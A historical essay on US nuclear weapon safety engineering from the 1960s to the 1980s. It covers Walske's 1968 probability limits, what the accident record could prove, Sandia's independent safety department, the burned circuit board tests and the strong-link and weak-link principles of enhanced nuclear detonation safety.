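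The calculation is correct if both numbers are. Designers could investigate the chance of a nuclear yield with tests and computer calculations. But they were guessing about future accidents when they estimated the chance that a fragment or a fire would set off the explosive at that exact point, and half of the design's claimed safety depended on that guess. Stevens cites the episode as an example of a basic weakness in probabilistic risk assessment, where an error in one estimate carries through to the final answer.

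The Military Liaison Committee sent the Atomic Energy Commission a new definition on 3 April 1968. Under it, if the high explosive detonates at any one point, the probability of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT equivalent must not exceed one in a million. The words "any one point" mean that even the worst point has to meet the limit, so the designer cannot count the chance that an accident would start the detonation somewhere else.

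### A limit without a unit

Separate limits applied to the electrical system. According to a 1974 review by a Sandia engineer, the requirements for the earliest sealed-pit weapons ranged from one in 20,000 to one in 100,000. By the 1960s the usual figure was one in a million. A typical requirement, for the W66 warhead of the Army's Sprint antimissile missile, limited the probability of a premature nuclear detonation from "random component failure within the warhead" to one in a million during storage, transport, handling, maintenance and checks before firing. This wording covers a part that breaks without an obvious cause, but it is much less clear that it covers one that fails in an aircraft fire.

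The limit also had no unit. It could have meant one in a million per weapon, per weapon system or per year for the whole stockpile. In 1967 Carl Walske, the chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, discussed the problem with four people from Sandia. Stevens credits Walske with the calculation that worried them. If the limit applied to each weapon and the country had 10,000 weapons, the national risk was 10,000 × 1/1,000,000, or about one in 100, which no politician could accept. (The calculation also lacks a unit of time, so the one in 100 could apply to a year or to the life of the stockpile.) Sandia's engineers explained that they had meant one in a million per accident involving one weapon.

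Walske issued new standard paragraphs on 14 March 1968. They apply to a warhead before launch that has received no signals except specified ones, such as those for monitoring:

- In normal environments, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion per warhead over its lifetime.
- In abnormal environments, it must not exceed one in a million per warhead for each accident or exposure.

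The letter defines a normal environment as one that the weapon must survive with its reliability intact. In an abnormal environment, such as a fire, the weapon must remain safe but does not have to work afterwards. This removes part of the conflict between "always" and "never", because a designer can let an accident ruin the weapon.

For 10,000 warheads, the limit for normal environments allows a combined risk of one in 100,000, which Stevens calls probably acceptable. The combined risk from accidents depends on how many there are. If 32 weapons that only just met the accident limit each went through one accident, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion would be about one in 31,000. The laboratories controlled the probability of a nuclear explosion in each accident, but the number of accidents depended on the services.

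The discussions began before the Thule crash, so the crash cannot have prompted them, although it happened less than eight weeks before Walske's letter. According to Donnell, the same two figures were still Department of Energy requirements in 2011.

The limits on accidental detonation were far stricter than the programme's limits on other kinds of failure. The original goal for duds was fewer than one in 50,000. In the early 1950s, when fissile material became less scarce, a joint committee with members from Los Alamos, Bell Telephone Laboratories and Sandia relaxed it to one in 100. The other figures in this table come from Stevens's history.

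| Unwanted event | Limit or goal | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon is a dud | 1 in 100 | per use |
| A released bomb detonates early and endangers its own side | usually 1 in 1,000 | per release |
| A launched warhead detonates before the final arming signal | 1 in 10,000 | per warhead |
| A warhead detonates in an accident | 1 in 1,000,000 | per accident or exposure |
| A warhead detonates in normal storage or handling | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | per warhead lifetime |

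On paper, the programme accepted a probability of a dud 10,000 times higher than that of a nuclear explosion in an accident. Tests can provide good evidence about a failure rate of one in 100, because nearly 300 trials without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below that level. But the safety limits were too strict to test in this way.

### What the accident record could prove

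None of the 32 accidents on the official list produced even a partial nuclear detonation. Statistically, this is some evidence that the weapons were safe, but far from enough to show that they were very safe.

Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) counts 23 weapons that were directly exposed to fire in accidents without a nuclear detonation. If each exposure had the same probability *p* of causing one, the chance of no detonation in all 23 would be (1 − *p*)²³, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 12 per cent. The record therefore gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 12 per cent per exposure. The actual risk may have been much lower, but the record of these fires alone cannot rule out a risk that high.

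If the risk had been one in 100 per fire, 10,000 times Walske's limit, there would still have been a 79 per cent chance of no nuclear explosion among the 23 weapons. Showing by trials alone that the risk was below one in a million, with the same 95 per cent confidence, would have taken about three million exposures without a nuclear explosion. Schlosser also reports that more than a thousand weapons were in accidents or incidents between 1950 and 1968. Even if all of these had seriously tested the weapon, which they did not, the upper bound on the risk would be about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 times the limit.

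The calculation also overstates how much the accident record shows about safety, because it assumes the exposures were alike and independent. Some accidents involved capsule bombs without their cores, so their outcomes provide no information about sealed-pit weapons. Several weapons were often in the same accident, so their outcomes were not independent. When a B-58 bomber slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill, Indiana, on 8 December 1964, parts of the five weapons on board burned in a single fire.

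Accidents also differed greatly. Three days before the Bunker Hill fire, technicians at a missile silo in South Dakota repeatedly removed and reinserted a fuse, which set off a small rocket near the top of the missile. The re-entry vehicle and its 1.2-megaton warhead then fell about 75 feet to the floor of the silo. A designer who had studied all the earlier bomber crashes would have learned little from them about this kind of accident.

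### Why engineers relied on predictable design

If trials could not prove that a weapon met the limit, engineers could try to calculate the probability of an accidental detonation. They could break the electrical system into parts, estimate how often each part failed, and combine the estimates in a fault tree, a diagram of all the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. In about 1970 the Livermore project group for a new Minuteman warhead seemed eager to do this. Defense Department contractors were already presenting fault trees with overall probabilities below one in ten billion. Stevens thought these figures unsupportable, because nobody had data on how often the parts failed in accidents.

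His department tested the method on an unclassified system so that security rules would not hinder the work. The engineers drew the circuit of an imaginary electric stove, with switches that worked much like those of an early nuclear weapon, and called the project HOTPOINT. Preliminary runs on Sandia's fastest scientific computer showed that a full analysis would have to consider an impractically large number of failure paths. Stevens and Don Gregson, his counterpart at Livermore, agreed not to assign probabilities in their nuclear safety analyses.

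Tom Brumleve, a safety specialist at Livermore, disagreed. He wanted to estimate safety statistically, using results from routine tests of parts taken from the stockpile. This would have been useful for normal environments, because parts taken from storage had already been through those conditions, but it could not have shown what the same parts would do in a fire. When Sandia tested components in extreme heat, insulation charred and began to conduct electricity. Donnell writes that designers had assumed, without technical evidence, that soldered joints would open in an accident or that a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud.

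Stevens's department therefore stopped trying to predict everything a complicated circuit might do in a fire and designed a few parts whose behaviour it could predict. For example, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate can contain a material that always fails at a certain temperature, which engineers can check by heating many copies of the part. If the barrier that keeps electricity away from the detonators still works above that temperature, a fire disables the weapon before the barrier fails. This idea became the basis of enhanced nuclear detonation safety.

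Donnell takes the same view of testing. Facilities do not exist for all the required environments, full tests destroy expensive weapons, and no number of tests would cover every possible accident. The argument from design still depends on someone's judgement that the part will fail in time in a crash as well as in an oven, but a critic can examine and test that claim much more easily than an estimate of one in ten billion.

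Stevens accepted probabilities where data existed. From 1973 to 1977, a study using a method he had devised examined how the civilian weapons agency moved nuclear weapons by road, rail and air. The study used national accident rates for all three and compared the risk before and after possible improvements, without relying on the absolute figures. It found that aircraft crashes at take-off and landing were the main danger. The agency stopped air shipments, redesigned its rail cars and bought special trailers. Accident statistics were useful here because trucks and aircraft have many accidents, whereas nuclear weapons have had very few, none of which caused a nuclear detonation.

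### What a fixed limit did in negotiations

The accident limit was useful to an official who had to defend it, even though nobody could verify it. In July 1972 the Army's Safeguard office went to Walske to challenge its own safety committee's finding against the missile system. The Army's briefer showed a slide with a looser limit than Walske's, explaining that one in a million still applied to the warhead and that the looser figure was for the complete weapon, including the Army's adaption kit. Walske, who had written the original limit, objected strongly and asked whether anybody could support even the looser number. Nobody spoke until Stevens said that Sandia's research had found that hardware behaved unpredictably in abnormal environments.

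Walske could tell, without having to understand the missile's circuits, that the Army had changed the numerical limit. Under the study groups' qualitative standards, the same change could have passed as a difference of opinion about what counted as a safe design. Stevens records that Walske grimaced when Julian Pulley, the chairman of the Army's committee, told the meeting that his committee used only the qualitative standards of the 1960 directive and did not recognise the numerical ones.

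Walske ordered a quantitative assessment of the whole system. Its most important result came from ordinary engineering analysis by Jack Hickman, from Stevens's department, who found that a single fault could defeat the safety arrangements in the Sprint missile's launch circuits. A short circuit from a large generator could carry enough energy to burn open a safety switch and set off the launch functions. The numerical limit had given Walske a reason to order the assessment, but nobody could have worked out from it where to look for faults.

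The 1968 limits had met little resistance, perhaps because they seemed to impose no burden. Walske wrote in his letter that he did not expect them to increase the time or cost of developing weapons. They also applied only to future weapons, so the services did not have to change anything they already had. If people at the laboratories believed that their designs already met the limits, they were relying on the same assumptions about accidents that Sandia's tests soon undermined.

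A good argument supports Stevens's rule that a design earns no credit for being safer than the limit requires. The laboratories competed for work, and any of them could have called its design "safer" to win a contract or justify a heavier weapon. A fixed limit prevents endless disputes over which design is safer. It also reassures the services that safety engineers will not keep demanding more once a design has passed.

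The rule works badly when nobody can measure whether a design has passed. Suppose designers claim that two weapons each meet the one-in-a-million limit. One has a barrier that engineers have tested in fires, while the claim for the other rests on a fault tree full of estimates. Under the rule, the customer should choose between them on cost, size and weight, although the evidence for the tested barrier is much better. Stevens himself writes that risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known". If so, a threshold also needs a standard for what counts as evidence that a weapon meets it, which Walske's two limits did not include.

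### What the limits left out

No bomb gave a nuclear yield at Palomares or Thule, so the outcome of both accidents was acceptable under the 1968 limits. But the accidents contaminated land and sea ice with plutonium and required long negotiations with foreign governments over the clean-up. One-point safety does not prevent this kind of damage, because it limits only the chance of a nuclear yield after the high explosive has gone off.

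Stevens tried to find a numerical limit for plutonium scatter by asking a small group at Sandia what probability the public might accept. The group concluded that a suitable goal would place intolerable constraints on weapon design. Setting a limit for deliberate acts was even harder, since their probability depends on what an enemy or a disloyal soldier decides to do, and the work stopped. In 1971 another Sandia committee, which included Stevens, recommended a contamination programme second in priority only to nuclear safety. By 2011, according to Donnell, separate requirements covered the dispersal of fissile material.

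The programme understandably dealt with nuclear detonation first, because the consequences would have been much worse. But having a precise limit for detonation made it easier to call a weapon safe even though there was no limit for plutonium scatter. The services could meet the detonation limit with conventional high explosive, whereas reducing plutonium scatter required a stronger bomb case or a less sensitive explosive, both of which added size and weight.

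The limits also left out the small chance that an accident would set off the explosive at several points. Donnell writes that designers had to evaluate this possibility, but that there was still no design requirement for it in 2011. Walske's limits applied to each warhead separately, so they did not cover the related concern that one weapon's explosion might set off others stored or carried beside it. People in the programme called this the "popcorn" problem. The National Security Archive reports that Los Alamos studied it in 1960 and was still unsure about it in 1975.

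### Fewer accidents after 1968

Of the 32 accidents on the official list, 31 happened between 1950 and the end of 1968, or about 1.6 a year. The only later one was in 1980. At the earlier rate, there would have been about 20 accidents between 1969 and 1980, so the fall is much too large to be chance.

The new limits are a poor explanation for the decline in accidents. They concern how a weapon behaves in an accident, and better switches in a bomb do not make its aircraft less likely to crash. Most of Sandia's modern safety features also came too late. They first reached production with the B61-5 bomb in late 1977, more than nine years after the last accident then on the list.

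The end of airborne alert is a better explanation. Strategic Air Command reduced the flights after Palomares and stopped them after Thule. Stevens understood that the first reduction was mainly to save money, because land- and submarine-based missiles had taken over the most urgent targets. Far fewer bombers then flew with nuclear weapons. Bombers still stood loaded on the ground, where a fire could reach their weapons, but they no longer refuelled in mid-air with hydrogen bombs on board.

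The change probably did more to reduce the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion in those years than any improvement to the weapons. It also means the later record cannot show whether the weapons themselves had become safer, because so few of them were in serious accidents.

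## An independent safety department inside the weapons laboratory

When airborne alert ended in early 1968, Sandia had a few specialists who advised the study groups, but no organisation for making the weapons safer in a crash or a fire. Tom Brumleve, the safety specialist at Sandia's Livermore branch, had been calling for reforms for several years. Stevens recounts that Donald Cotter withdrew Brumleve's first paper on the subject, written in 1965, and told him to support his views with specific cases. Brumleve rewrote it around the mechanical safety devices his branch had developed. Managers thought the new evidence still did not support his conclusions, and Robert Peurifoy, who ran Brumleve's department, declined to approve publication.

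Jack Howard, who had recently become vice president for weapon development, sent the paper to selected reviewers instead. In late February 1968, about a month after the Thule crash, he called a meeting of directors, department managers and safety supervisors. Brumleve was the only person there without a management post. Stevens believes Sandia's management had never reviewed nuclear safety before. Howard asked Brumleve to decide how much effort the laboratory should put into defining accident conditions, and asked Leon Smith to recommend a safety philosophy.

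Smith wanted separate answers from two department managers. At Livermore, Cliff Selvage backed Brumleve's plan for a survey. Interviewers questioned twenty people at each of Sandia's two sites and repeated the interviews to reach a consensus. Stevens looked for technology that the laboratories had developed in the mid-1960s but hardly used in weapons. He found enough to propose a new strategic bomb as a test bed for it. Howard then raised safety work to department level and put Stevens in charge.

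### Reporting lines, staff and powers

John Hornbeck, Sandia's president, created the department in a reorganisation on 1 July 1968, which he intended mainly to move the laboratory's emphasis from engineering to science. Stevens had upset Hornbeck during a study the previous year and was glad to keep his rank. He reported to a director, Harlan Lenander, whose new directorate also contained the reliability assessors and the military liaison staff. These groups did not answer to the managers who developed weapons, but their directorate and the Albuquerque weapon projects were both part of Howard's organisation. A dispute between the safety staff and one of those projects could therefore reach Howard, who was responsible for delivering the weapon.

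The reliability assessors, who had been a separate group since 1951, were a precedent for an independent safety department. The committee that relaxed the goal for duds to one in 100 had concluded that nobody could verify a nuclear weapon's reliability without using it in war. Somebody had to judge it from indirect evidence, and Sandia gave the job to specialists with some independence from the designers. The same reasoning applied to accidents, but Sandia took another 17 years to act on it.

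Stevens asked for about six technical staff whom he could approve by name, a qualified supervisor and enough money for two years. In return, the department would produce a new approach to safety that was better by orders of magnitude. If it failed, Howard could disband it and send its people back to development work. Stevens is not sure that Howard really agreed to this bet, but he took it as his challenge and told his staff. Stan Spray, who had been working on advanced arming and firing systems, made a lateral move to supervise the main group. Sandia had just begun advertising vacancies across the laboratory, under rules that made it hard for managers to block a transfer, so Stevens could recruit engineers whom the weapon projects might have preferred to keep. They included an experienced component designer and a specialist in defeating weapon locks.

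The department had little formal power. Spray's group was supposed to develop new safety concepts, promote them to the weapon projects and advise the committees that coordinated each weapon with the military. Stevens stresses that none of his groups had the job of assessing or certifying the safety of a project's design. He had heard that some of Sandia's top managers regarded the department as a "conscience" and a "police" force, and he rejected both descriptions. Under his policy, responsibility for safety started with a weapon's project engineer and went up through the engineer's supervisors to the president of the laboratory. Stevens also thought that the president should personally tell Congress and the government whether the weapons were safe enough.

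The reasoning behind this policy was sound, since an engineer who expects another office to catch dangerous mistakes may look less hard for them. But it also meant that a weapon could go into production without the safety department's approval. Sandia has since added more formal checks. By 2011, according to Donnell, independent assessors from inside and outside the design organisation were reviewing weapons throughout the design process.

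### What the designers knew about accidents

Peurifoy had worked at Sandia since 1952, but he later said that he had not known about many accidents and incidents because he had no access to the information. Schlosser writes that the United States was often better at keeping secrets from its own weapon designers than from the Soviet Union. This is surprising, because the Air Force and the laboratories had begun to work together on accidents in the late 1950s. Information from that work apparently reached the people who dealt with accidents and safety studies, while most designers learned only about the crashes that made the news.

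Spray recalled that people in the programme seemed satisfied in those years. Bombers had crashed and the safety devices had worked, so the weapons looked safe. A designer who heard only that no nuclear explosion had occurred could easily agree. But the detailed reports also described what had gone wrong inside the weapons, such as switches that had operated without being touched.

Stevens was not convinced at first that accidents posed a grave threat, according to Schlosser, who interviewed him, but he changed his mind after reading the accident and incident reports available to him as head of the new department. He concluded that the record was too thin to support the assurances Sandia had been giving. In 1968 and 1969 he also watched military units handle nuclear weapons around the world, which few if any of his colleagues had done. Peurifoy read all the known reports after he became a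 director in 1973, and said they "scared the hell out of me". Cascade PBS's *Command and Control, Accident Report* describes both men as shocked by how vulnerable the weapons were.

Schlosser writes that Peurifoy learned in the mid-1970s that the armed services had stopped telling him about nuclear weapon accidents. The claim presumably comes from Peurifoy, and the services may have had an explanation. The official list contains no accidents between 1968 and 1980, so if the services were withholding anything, it was probably reports of lesser incidents. Some of this information still reached Sandia, including the F-4 faults it cited in the B61-5 dispute.

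Losing even some of these reports would have mattered, because serious accidents were rare and faults in ordinary handling were some of the best evidence of how the equipment behaved outside the laboratory. The services owned the reports, and Sandia's safety department had no power to demand them.

### Burned boards and melted solder

Stevens put the safety parts on a table, stated how each would behave in an accident and invited sceptics to challenge him. He did this instead of calculating probabilities, and it required his engineers to know what heat, impact and stray current did to the materials in a weapon.

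Spray's group and Sandia's materials specialists worked on this from 1969 to 1972. At first they hoped to write a handbook on how materials behave in severe conditions, like the ones engineers already had for normal conditions. Stevens later called this goal naive. They spent about two years testing bare parts, such as the plastic coating on copper wire, then moved on to parts encased in protective plastic, including printed circuit boards. Schlosser writes that the group burned, baked and crushed components to find their flaws.

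The most alarming result concerned the plastic that insulates the conductors on a circuit board from each other. When this plastic gets very hot without oxygen, it decomposes into char, which conducts electricity. The insulation does not recover when the fire goes out. By early 1972 the engineers had found that, over a certain range of temperatures and times, designers should expect short circuits in every combination of board and plastic tested. Current could then pass between points that the circuit diagram showed as unconnected, so the diagram was no longer a reliable guide.

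Schlosser attributes the effect to the board's fibreglass. Spray has since said that the conducting material was the plastic around the board, and Stevens's history supports him.

Some designs used a heat-sensitive fuse whose solder was supposed to melt in a fire and break the circuit. Schlosser reports that the melted solder could flow back into place and reconnect the wires. An engineer who checked only whether the solder melted would have passed the fuse as safe. Donnell adds that some short circuits could cause further faults and increase the danger.

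In one test, the engineers passed a very high current through the ground circuit of an encased board from the W72, a warhead for the Walleye guided bomb. Charring and splashes of metal created new paths between circuits. Development of the W72 had just finished, and the production plants had made about five. Sandia's management urged the Atomic Energy Commission's Albuquerque office to stop production and recall the warheads, which the military had received but not yet deployed. Sandia then designed electrical fuses to prevent such high currents. Both the recalled warheads and those produced later got these fuses.

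Stevens counts this as at least the fifth time that the weapons laboratories had acted on a safety fault in their own designs. The episode is good evidence that Sandia's managers would accept embarrassing news from the new department. But they had to recall only about five warheads, none of which was in service. A similar fault in hundreds of bombs on alert would have been much harder to admit and to fix.

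### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

The experiments supported Sandia's new approach to safety but were not its only source. The basic idea came from the difficulty of calculating what ordinary circuits would do. Spray's group had it by mid-1969, published it inside Sandia by spring 1970 and briefed the Defense Department by the end of that year. The most striking tests on encased circuit boards came later, in 1971 and 1972. The tests confirmed that the problem was real and gave the engineers something to show other designers.

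Part of the approach was older than the department. In July 1966 Peurifoy had suggested safety switches that would operate only on a special signal. The existing switches worked on a plain 28-volt supply, which a fault in an aircraft could easily provide. Sandia built such a switch, which operated only on a coded train of pulses, for Project Crescent. This study of an extremely safe bomb grew out of Stevens's proposal and ran from 1968 to 1970. Its main idea was to put the bomb in a very strong, insulated case, so that even a severe crash would not set off the high explosive. The case would have made the bomb several inches wider and proportionately heavier, and Stevens thought the Air Force would probably not want it. The switch was much easier than the case to use in other weapons.

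Enhanced nuclear detonation safety, or ENDS, combined these ideas into three principles. Donnell defines one of them, *isolation*, as the predictable separation of a weapon's parts from energy that could make them work. Engineers put the parts essential for a nuclear detonation inside an area called the exclusion region. A barrier surrounds this region, and switches called strong links block the only intended way in. The strong links have to withstand severe accidents and stay locked until they receive the right signal.

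*Incompatibility* means that the weapon responds only to energy or information that an accident is very unlikely to produce. The signal that unlocks a strong link has a special pattern, so a steady voltage from a damaged cable will not open it. The pattern also solves the problem exposed at Goldsboro, because only a person who intends to use the weapon should send it. Designers also choose essential parts that need an unusual form of electrical energy. Every barrier lets a little energy through, and the choice of parts determines how much the design can tolerate.

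*Inoperability* means that an accident disables the weapon permanently before it defeats the barrier. Engineers use the term "weak link" for the essential part that fails first. Without a weak link, the barrier would have to survive every accident for any length of time, and nobody can build such a barrier.

### How the design deals with a fire

Suppose a bomber catches fire on the ground with an ENDS weapon on board. Burning fuel chars the insulation in the aircraft and in the outer parts of the weapon. Wires that should be separate may connect, and current from the aircraft or a battery may flow where it should not. The designers assume that this current will reach the barrier, rather than trying to predict its route.

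The strong links are still locked. The stray current may have enough voltage to operate an ordinary switch, but it does not have the pattern required to unlock them. Heat spreads into the exclusion region until the weak link gets hot enough to fail, and the weapon loses a part it needs for a nuclear detonation. If the fire continues, the strong links or the barrier may also fail and let current in, but the weapon can no longer produce a nuclear explosion.

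The weak link must fail before the barrier does. If a fire heated one side of the weapon, the barrier on that side might fail while a distant weak link was still cool. Engineers therefore place the two close together, an arrangement called collocation. *Nuclear Weapon Safety*, the abstract of a tutorial by Sandia engineers, lists collocation, strong links, weak links and barriers as the basis of current designs.

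Real accidents may also combine several kinds of damage. A crash could tear the barrier open before fire heats the weak link. Donnell writes that designers should assume that fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity may occur together, or one after another in the worst possible order. Sandia requires at least three safety subsystems in each weapon, usually two for accidents and one for normal conditions. Each should work without power or a command at the time of the accident.

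The design protects only against a nuclear detonation triggered through the weapon's electrical system. Heat can still set off the conventional high explosive directly, and the weapon then depends on one-point safety to prevent a nuclear detonation.

### Influence without authority

Spray attributed his success partly to his lack of power. Decades later he recalled, "I had no authority and did not want it". He was a colleague of the designers, not an outside consultant, and his group reported directly to upper management instead of through the people who ran weapon projects. He believed this independence made designers listen more carefully. He tried to explain each fault and the options for fixing it so well that the project would no longer need him. Some suggestions met resistance, and he occasionally took a dispute to Howard, but he said this became rare.

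The results are consistent with Spray's account. Hundreds of Sandia employees took his classes each year, where they could see the damaged hardware. A version of the "burned board" briefing was still being given as a conference tutorial more than seventy years after Hiroshima. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, names Stevens and Spray among the "foundational innovators" of the field. Designers probably would not have kept teaching an approach for so long if they had adopted it only to satisfy an inspector.

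But Spray had more support than the phrase "no authority" suggests. The designers knew he could go to Howard, so that option may have influenced them even though he rarely used it. Stevens also had an understanding, which he believes was with Howard, that only Spray's group would develop safety concepts for the whole laboratory. A project that disliked ENDS could not easily turn to another group for a more convenient alternative.

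An early meeting shows how much this support mattered. In 1969, when Spray's group was about a month old, Sandia's top managers reviewed the warhead for the Spartan antimissile missile with Stevens present. Stevens admits that he knew very little about the warhead or even about design safety, but he argued for a strict limit on plutonium scatter, which would have required special shielding in the design proposed by Sandia's Livermore branch. The Livermore design soon lost support, and a conventional electrical design replaced it. The presence of the laboratory's president probably had more to do with this than Stevens's technical arguments did.

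Like Spray, Brumleve was a colleague with technical knowledge, but he worked within a development organisation, where his own manager could stop him from publishing. This supports Spray's view that independence helped. The comparison is imperfect because Brumleve's managers thought he lacked convincing cases, while Spray could put a charred circuit board on the table.

Spray's independence was also incomplete in a way he did not mention, because his group invented a new safety design and then advised projects on whether their weapons needed it. Stevens thought he had agreed with Howard that the department would close unless it produced something much better than the older designs, which would have given the staff another reason to find those designs inadequate. The experiments were a good safeguard against this bias because other engineers could heat the same plastic and check whether it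 conducted.

Influence inside Sandia did not carry over to other organisations. In late 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission's headquarters reviewed its own safety programme and asked Stevens for a framework. He suggested that headquarters use probability models to decide which operations needed attention, and that it add plutonium scatter to the programme. Stevens says that bureaucratic manoeuvring at headquarters stalled both ideas for three to five years.

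### Three conditions for good assessment

In the foreword to his history, Stevens sets out what an agency needs if it is to assess safety, security and control of use properly:

- Managers at every level must be firmly committed to the work.
- The staff who carry out and present the assessment must have a degree of independence.
- The same staff must be deeply immersed in the relevant science and technology, beyond the methods of assessment.

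He ranks deep technical knowledge as the most important of these. His experience with the Safeguard missile system helps to explain why. The Army had calculated the system's risk of accidental detonation with a computer code written by a former member of Sandia's reliability organisation, which had studied premature detonation only under normal conditions. The code may have been good enough for a weapon in storage, but it could not predict what a charred circuit would do. An analyst who knew only the method could have run the code correctly and still produced a meaningless figure for a weapon in a fire.

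Jack Hickman's work on the same system shows that immersion required uninterrupted time to study. Hickman was working on the joint assessment for Stevens's department, and he complained that visits to contractors left him no time to read their reports. Stevens made a week of visits in his place so that Hickman could stay in his office and work. Using data from Spray's group, Hickman found the single fault in the Sprint missile that could bypass its safety switch. The other members of the study might have missed it even if they had visited every contractor.

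Management support also mattered in this dispute. Stevens had promised to back Donald Lewis, the adviser who helped persuade the Army's safety committee to find against the system. Without that promise, Lewis would have faced an angry Army project office largely on his own.

Stevens's ranking is persuasive when the main danger is a fault that nobody has noticed, as it was at Sandia in 1968. Expertise helps less when everybody knows about a fault and somebody in authority prefers not to fix it. An expert then needs the independence to keep raising the problem and a manager who will act on it.

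Even a department that met all three conditions could only recommend a change. If a weapon project's team rejected it, someone with authority over the design had to decide. In September 1973 Peurifoy became a director of weapon development, and unlike Spray, he could order his designers to use the new safety parts.

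## Authority over new weapon designs

Peurifoy told his designers to put ENDS into every new weapon, and he refused to sign the release of any design that lacked it. He had been less strict in 1958, when his team at first planned the XW-49 warhead without any safety switch.

### From requirement to stockpile

The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), written by a panel of three physicists under Sidney Drell, describes the early phases of a weapon's development. Phase 1 was a study of the concept and Phase 2 a study of its feasibility. Los Alamos and Livermore could compete in both. The laboratory that won the job then settled the design in Phase 2A and did the detailed engineering in Phase 3. Sandia worked with that laboratory. After that, the factories prepared for production, built the first weapons and then made them in quantity.

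The military characteristics ranked the requirements that designers had to meet. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) lists them in order of priority: nuclear safety, size and weight, plutonium dispersal safety, operational reliability, yield, economical use of nuclear materials, and simplicity of operation. If two requirements conflicted, the designers had to meet the higher one while giving up as little as possible of the lower. Preventing an accidental nuclear explosion therefore formally came before everything else, but preventing the scatter of plutonium ranked below size and weight.

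A weapon needed formal approval at several points on this path. The Defense Department approved the requirements at the start. Before production, the laboratory had to release its design to the factories, which required a responsible manager's signature. At that stage, a fault could still be corrected on the drawings. Finally, the service could not declare the weapon operational until the safety rules had been approved. By then the weapon existed and its crews were waiting for it, so an objection to the rules was hard to accept, as Sandia found with the B61-5.

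### Peurifoy's signature

Unlike Stevens's safety department, Peurifoy could withhold a signature the project needed. His superiors could have overruled him or found somebody else to sign, but they would then have released a weapon that their own director of development considered unsafe. He was also responsible for delivering weapons on time, so nobody could easily dismiss his refusal as the complaint of an office with no schedule to meet.

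The order probably mattered more in daily work than the threat. A team that knew from the start it had to include strong links and weak links could leave room for them. Unlike Delfred Olson with his faulty switch in 1954, a team under Peurifoy's rule dealt with the main safety features before it had a delivery date to meet.

The first weapon with ENDS was the B61-5 bomb in 1977. Insensitive high explosive is much harder to set off by fire or impact than conventional explosive, and sources differ on when it entered the stockpile. The House Armed Services Committee's panel gives 1979. Kidder (1991), in *Report to Congress*, writes that all warheads that entered before 1978 used conventional explosive, and the first weapons he lists with insensitive explosive are two versions of the B61 that entered in 1980. The dates may differ because one source counts from when the first weapons were built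 and the other from when they were delivered.

Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, graded each type of weapon by its safety features. The table below lists the features that some of his grades stand for. A fire-resistant pit has a metal shell that can hold molten plutonium during a fuel fire.

| Weapon | Entered stockpile | ENDS | Insensitive explosive | Fire-resistant pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
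| B61-5 tactical bomb | 1977 | yes | no | no |
| W76, Trident I missile | 1979 | yes | no | no |
| W78, Minuteman III missile | 1980 | yes | no | no |
| B61-3 and B61-4 tactical bombs | 1980 | yes | yes | no |
| W70-3, Lance missile | 1981 | no | no | no |
| W80-1, air-launched cruise missile | 1982 | yes | yes | no |
| B83 strategic bomb | 1983 | yes | yes | yes |
| W87, MX missile | 1986 | yes | yes | yes |
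| W88, Trident II missile | 1990 | yes | no | no |

ENDS spread to new weapons of every kind, including bombs, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. The exception was the Lance warhead, possibly because it was a new version of a 1973 warhead and Peurifoy's order applied only to the projects under him. Insensitive explosive was used in the aircraft weapons and one of the long-range missiles, but not in the Navy's missiles.

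### The Air Force's conditions

The Air Force accepted the new safety devices on the condition that they required no changes to existing aircraft, gave the crew no extra tasks, and cost the Air Force no money.

All three conditions concern burdens on the Air Force. An aircraft in a workshop is not on alert, and an extra step in a take-off drill takes seconds and gives the crew another chance to make a mistake. The third condition mostly preserved the existing arrangement, since the civilian agency already paid for the weapons, but it did rule out a repeat of the late 1950s, when Sandia designed a better cockpit control box and needed the services to buy it.

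ENDS could usually meet these conditions. The House Armed Services Committee's panel called it relatively simple and inexpensive, and the civilian agency paid for most of the equipment because it was inside the weapon. The Air Force got a safer bomb without giving up much that it valued, so its acceptance of ENDS is only weak evidence that it had come to share Peurifoy's view of the danger.

The ban on changing aircraft reduced safety in at least one case. Because the old F-4 fighter-bomber would not be modified, the B61-5 would not receive the signals it needed, so Sandia fitted the bypass switch that later caused the dispute over the safety rules. The Air Force could reasonably argue that it should not rebuild an aircraft that was about to lose its nuclear mission.

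### The W47 and the case for caution

The services had good reason to be wary of safety devices. A hastily designed mechanical device had jammed in the W47, the Livermore warhead for the Navy's Polaris missile. Such a device prevents a nuclear explosion until someone arms the warhead. If it jams, the high explosive goes off but produces no significant nuclear yield.

Schlosser writes that almost no confidence remained that the W47 would work. Livermore tried for four years to repair the mechanism and failed, and all the warheads had to be replaced. This was about the worst failure of "always" the Navy could have had, because Polaris submarines were supposed to survive a surprise attack and retaliate, and for a time many of their missiles might have delivered duds. The submarines would have looked as formidable as before to anyone who didn't know about the problem with the warhead.

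*Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans* partly blames haste, arguing that the W47 and two other warheads entered the stockpile without adequate testing. Miller and colleagues, who also worked at Livermore, thought that no weapon could be thoroughly tested. They report that a third of the designs deployed since 1958 had seemed reliable when they entered service but later needed nuclear tests to resolve problems. They add that a design that worked in its first test sometimes falls short after designers add safety or security features. These findings supported their case against limits on nuclear testing, but the W47's problems were real and had been very expensive for the Navy.

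ENDS carried a similar risk, because it puts two strong links in the path that fires the weapon. The House Armed Services Committee's panel explains why there are two. Tests and analysis gave confidence that one strong link would fail to isolate the warhead in fewer than one in 1,000 accidents. If the second link fails independently of the first, the chance that both fail is less than one in a million, the limit Walske set in 1968. But both links also have to close when the weapon's use is ordered, so the second makes a dud a little more likely. The duplicate parts in the earliest bombs had the opposite effect, making duds less likely and accidental detonation more likely.

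The sensible response to the W47 was to test safety devices as thoroughly as any other part that could make the weapon fail. Engineers could run ordinary tests on large numbers of strong links without a nuclear explosion. The services could therefore check whether a strong link would work when needed, but they had to take much of the claim about accidents on trust.

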